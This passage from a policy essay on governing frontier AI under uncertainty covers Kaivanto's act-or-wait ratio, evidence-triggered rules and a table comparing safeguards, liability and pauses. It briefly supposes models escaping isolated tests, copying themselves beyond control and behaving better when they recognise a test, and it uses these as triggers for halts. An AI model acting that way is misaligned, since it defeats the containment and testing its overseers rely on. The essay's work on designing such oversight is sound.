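An agency can collect reports for years without using them. When Bullock (2026) published a short version of the argument in July, one reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, and they mention rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, but they don't say which events should count.

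They also deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, although they think the classic catastrophe scenarios require the executive to act quickly and decisively. They fear that governments would abuse such powers, and cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to punish the company over a contract negotiation by using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. The fear is reasonable, but leaving these powers out means that a government could follow their advice, see a catastrophe coming and still lack the authority to stop it.

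Warning signs may also come too late. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but four months after the attack Congress had still not passed the FRONTIER Act. This delay casts doubt on the common assumption that some accident will prompt politicians to pass safety laws in time. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes that assumption, which its writer once shared.

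Winter and Bullock reply that governments should build institutions now because delays are long. Doing so shortens the delay but doesn't guarantee enough time. If a new law takes two years and a dangerous capability spreads eight months after the first warning, legislators would have to start 16 months before the warning. They can do that only by passing a law in advance that specifies what will happen when the warning comes.

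Critics can also object that the approach suits AI companies. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* discussed this concern with Bullock. Winter and Bullock themselves note that companies didn't oppose the basic idea of the Biden-era reporting rule and that some have asked for audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework in which OpenAI asks for a stronger federal testing centre and a federal version of the state laws that would override the originals.

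Bullock answers that capable regulators would benefit both the public and the companies. If the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies might prefer a government that could respond competently and precisely. He and Winter add that people who want stricter laws should still support these policies, because the policies are politically realistic and don't stop anyone from asking for more.

A company's support is decent evidence that a measure is cheap, but weak evidence that it is enough. The federal override deserves more suspicion than the testing centre because it removes options. Winter and Bullock would let Congress displace state laws only after it has decided what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a mistaken ban on state regulation could last a long time.

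### When is it best to wait and monitor?

The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers a more formal way to decide between acting and waiting. Regulators can make two mistakes: blocking a harmless technology or allowing a dangerous one. Kaivanto's model compares what the two mistakes cost on average:

ratio = expected cost of mistaken blocking / expected cost of mistaken approval

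Regulators should intervene at once when the ratio is very small, allow the technology when it is very large, and wait and monitor in between. Kaivanto compares the first case to a red traffic light and the last to an amber one.

The width of the amber zone depends on how well scientists can tell dangerous technologies from harmless ones. Kaivanto models this ability with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. If scientists can't tell the difference at all, there is no amber zone, because regulators would learn nothing from monitoring. They should then block the technology if the ratio is below 1 and allow it if the ratio is above 1.

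A simplified example shows why a test's accuracy matters. Suppose blocking a harmless model would cost $10 billion and allowing a dangerous one would cost $10 trillion. If the model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the ratio of the expected loss from blocking it to the expected loss from allowing it is about 0.1. The regulator has a test that is right 90 percent of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 900. Allowing it would still carry an expected loss of about $11 billion, which is more than the loss from blocking it, so the regulator should block the model whatever the result.

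If the test is right 99 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $1 billion. The regulator should then allow a model that passes and block one that fails, instead of blocking both. The better test therefore benefits the developer as well as the public.

The better test also makes the exact probability less important. In this example, following the test is the best policy if the initial chance of danger is anywhere between about 1 in 100,000 and 9 percent, so officials need to know only that the chance is in that range. This is useful under the catastrophe exception, although nobody has shown that a test for catastrophic AI risk is right 99 percent of the time.

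The model can't help people who give one side infinite weight. If any chance of extinction outweighs any benefit, or any loss of innovation outweighs any danger, there is no ratio to calculate. Distrust causes a similar problem, because people who don't believe the scientists learn nothing from a test. Each group then falls back on its own view of the possible losses, and the groups move further apart. That is a good reason to have outside experts conduct the tests, particularly where the developer would profit from a pass.

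Kaivanto's example of an amber light is the regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a company may use a new product for a limited time and on a limited scale while regulators watch. The limits keep the harm from a mistake small enough for waiting to make sense. For general-purpose models, regulators must ensure that the limits hold, because a model that escapes its test environment, or whose weights anyone can download, is no longer in a small trial.

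### Rules that tighten on evidence

Governments can write the move from amber to red into law before they need it. *Question 9*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), recommends setting clear warning signs and thresholds in advance. Its candidates include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, cyberattacks, computing power, job losses and lawsuits. Demonstrated abilities and attacks are the most useful warning signs of catastrophic risk, because job losses can rise without any danger of catastrophe.

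A rule that tightens on evidence needs four parts. A rule based on the accidents of 2026 could look like this:

- **Observation:** during an isolated test, a model reaches an outside computer without permission.
- **Response:** the developer stops every run that uses the same model or the same isolation system, and informs the regulator.
- **Deadline:** the developer has one hour to stop the runs and 72 hours to send the report.
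- **Release:** the developer may restart once it has repaired the fault and outside testers can't reproduce the escape. The order lapses after 90 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for extending it.

Each part prevents a different failure. Without a definite observation, the developer can argue that the event wasn't serious, and without a definite response, officials have to design one during an emergency. A deadline keeps the developer from investigating for weeks while the model runs, and a condition for release keeps a temporary halt from becoming permanent.

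The release condition should specify how many attempts the testers must make. Suppose a model still escapes in one attempt out of ten. The chance that it stays contained in all 44 of 44 attempts is about 1 percent, so 44 attempts without an escape are good evidence that the escape rate is lower than one in ten. To rule out an escape rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence, testers need about 460 such attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

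A stricter response needs stronger evidence, because false alarms become more expensive. If developers run 50 tests a year and 2 percent of them give a false alarm, one developer a year will stop unnecessarily, which is tolerable, but an industry-wide pause might cost $25 billion a month. Regulators could therefore require two independent tests to agree before ordering one, which would cut false alarms to one in 2,500 cases, or one every 50 years. But they would also miss more real dangers. If each test detects 90 percent of them, only 81 percent will trigger both.

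Developers can also avoid triggering a rule by not looking for the evidence. The law therefore has to make tests compulsory, protect employees who report problems and require incident reports to cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. California's existing law is narrower and would not cover many of the escapes this rule depends on.

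Tightening rules also partly address skeptics' fear that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. A broad emergency power lets officials decide when an emergency exists and what to do about it, whereas legislators writing a tightening rule settle both questions in public beforehand, and a court can check whether the triggering event occurred. Because this makes the rule less flexible, the legislature still has to review the list of observations as models change.

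### An order of use

Option value and the experience of 2026 suggest starting with reporting, outside testing, whistleblower protection, and compulsory safeguards against failures that developers have already had. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which companies have these duties, as long as they can also add a dangerous model that falls below it. Courts can apply liability from the start because it needs no new agency, but compulsory insurance will take longer to design.

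The next step is for one developer to halt after a definite failure. If the same danger appears at several companies and safeguards don't contain it, a short pause by all the leading developers becomes reasonable. National moratoriums and international bans come last because they cost the most and do the most damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

This order runs from cheap to expensive, but governments shouldn't have to try every step in turn. If a test showed that a model could escape and copy itself beyond anyone's control, a government shouldn't wait for a fine or a lawsuit to fail first. The triggers should allow it to order a halt immediately when the evidence is this serious.

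The table compares the four families on the five tests for a precaution.

| Test | Targeted safeguards | Compute-threshold regulation | Liability and insurance | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reduce the risk? | Yes for some dangers, with the best evidence on hacking | Only through the duties it triggers | Yes for harm that victims can trace and developers can pay for, weakly for the largest catastrophes | Yes after a known failure, uncertain for a national moratorium |
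| Is there no cheaper means? | Mostly passes | Passes as a first filter if regulators can add models below the threshold | Passes where developers can pay, otherwise direct rules are more reliable | Passes only when safeguards have failed |
| Is the loss acceptable? | Yes, if few legitimate users lose access | Yes for testing, security and disclosure, doubtful for a licence that delays every model | Yes, if damages and premiums roughly match the harm | Yes if short, no if permanent |
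| Does it avoid new catastrophic risks? | Yes, with strong isolation during tests | Probably, while compliance is cheap | Probably, unless developers hide near misses or a low cap makes them reckless | Mostly for company and triggered pauses, doubtful for moratoriums and bans |
| Can people reverse it? | Almost always | Yes, by repeal or expiry | Mostly, though liability caps can last for decades | Yes with an expiry date, with difficulty for an international ban |
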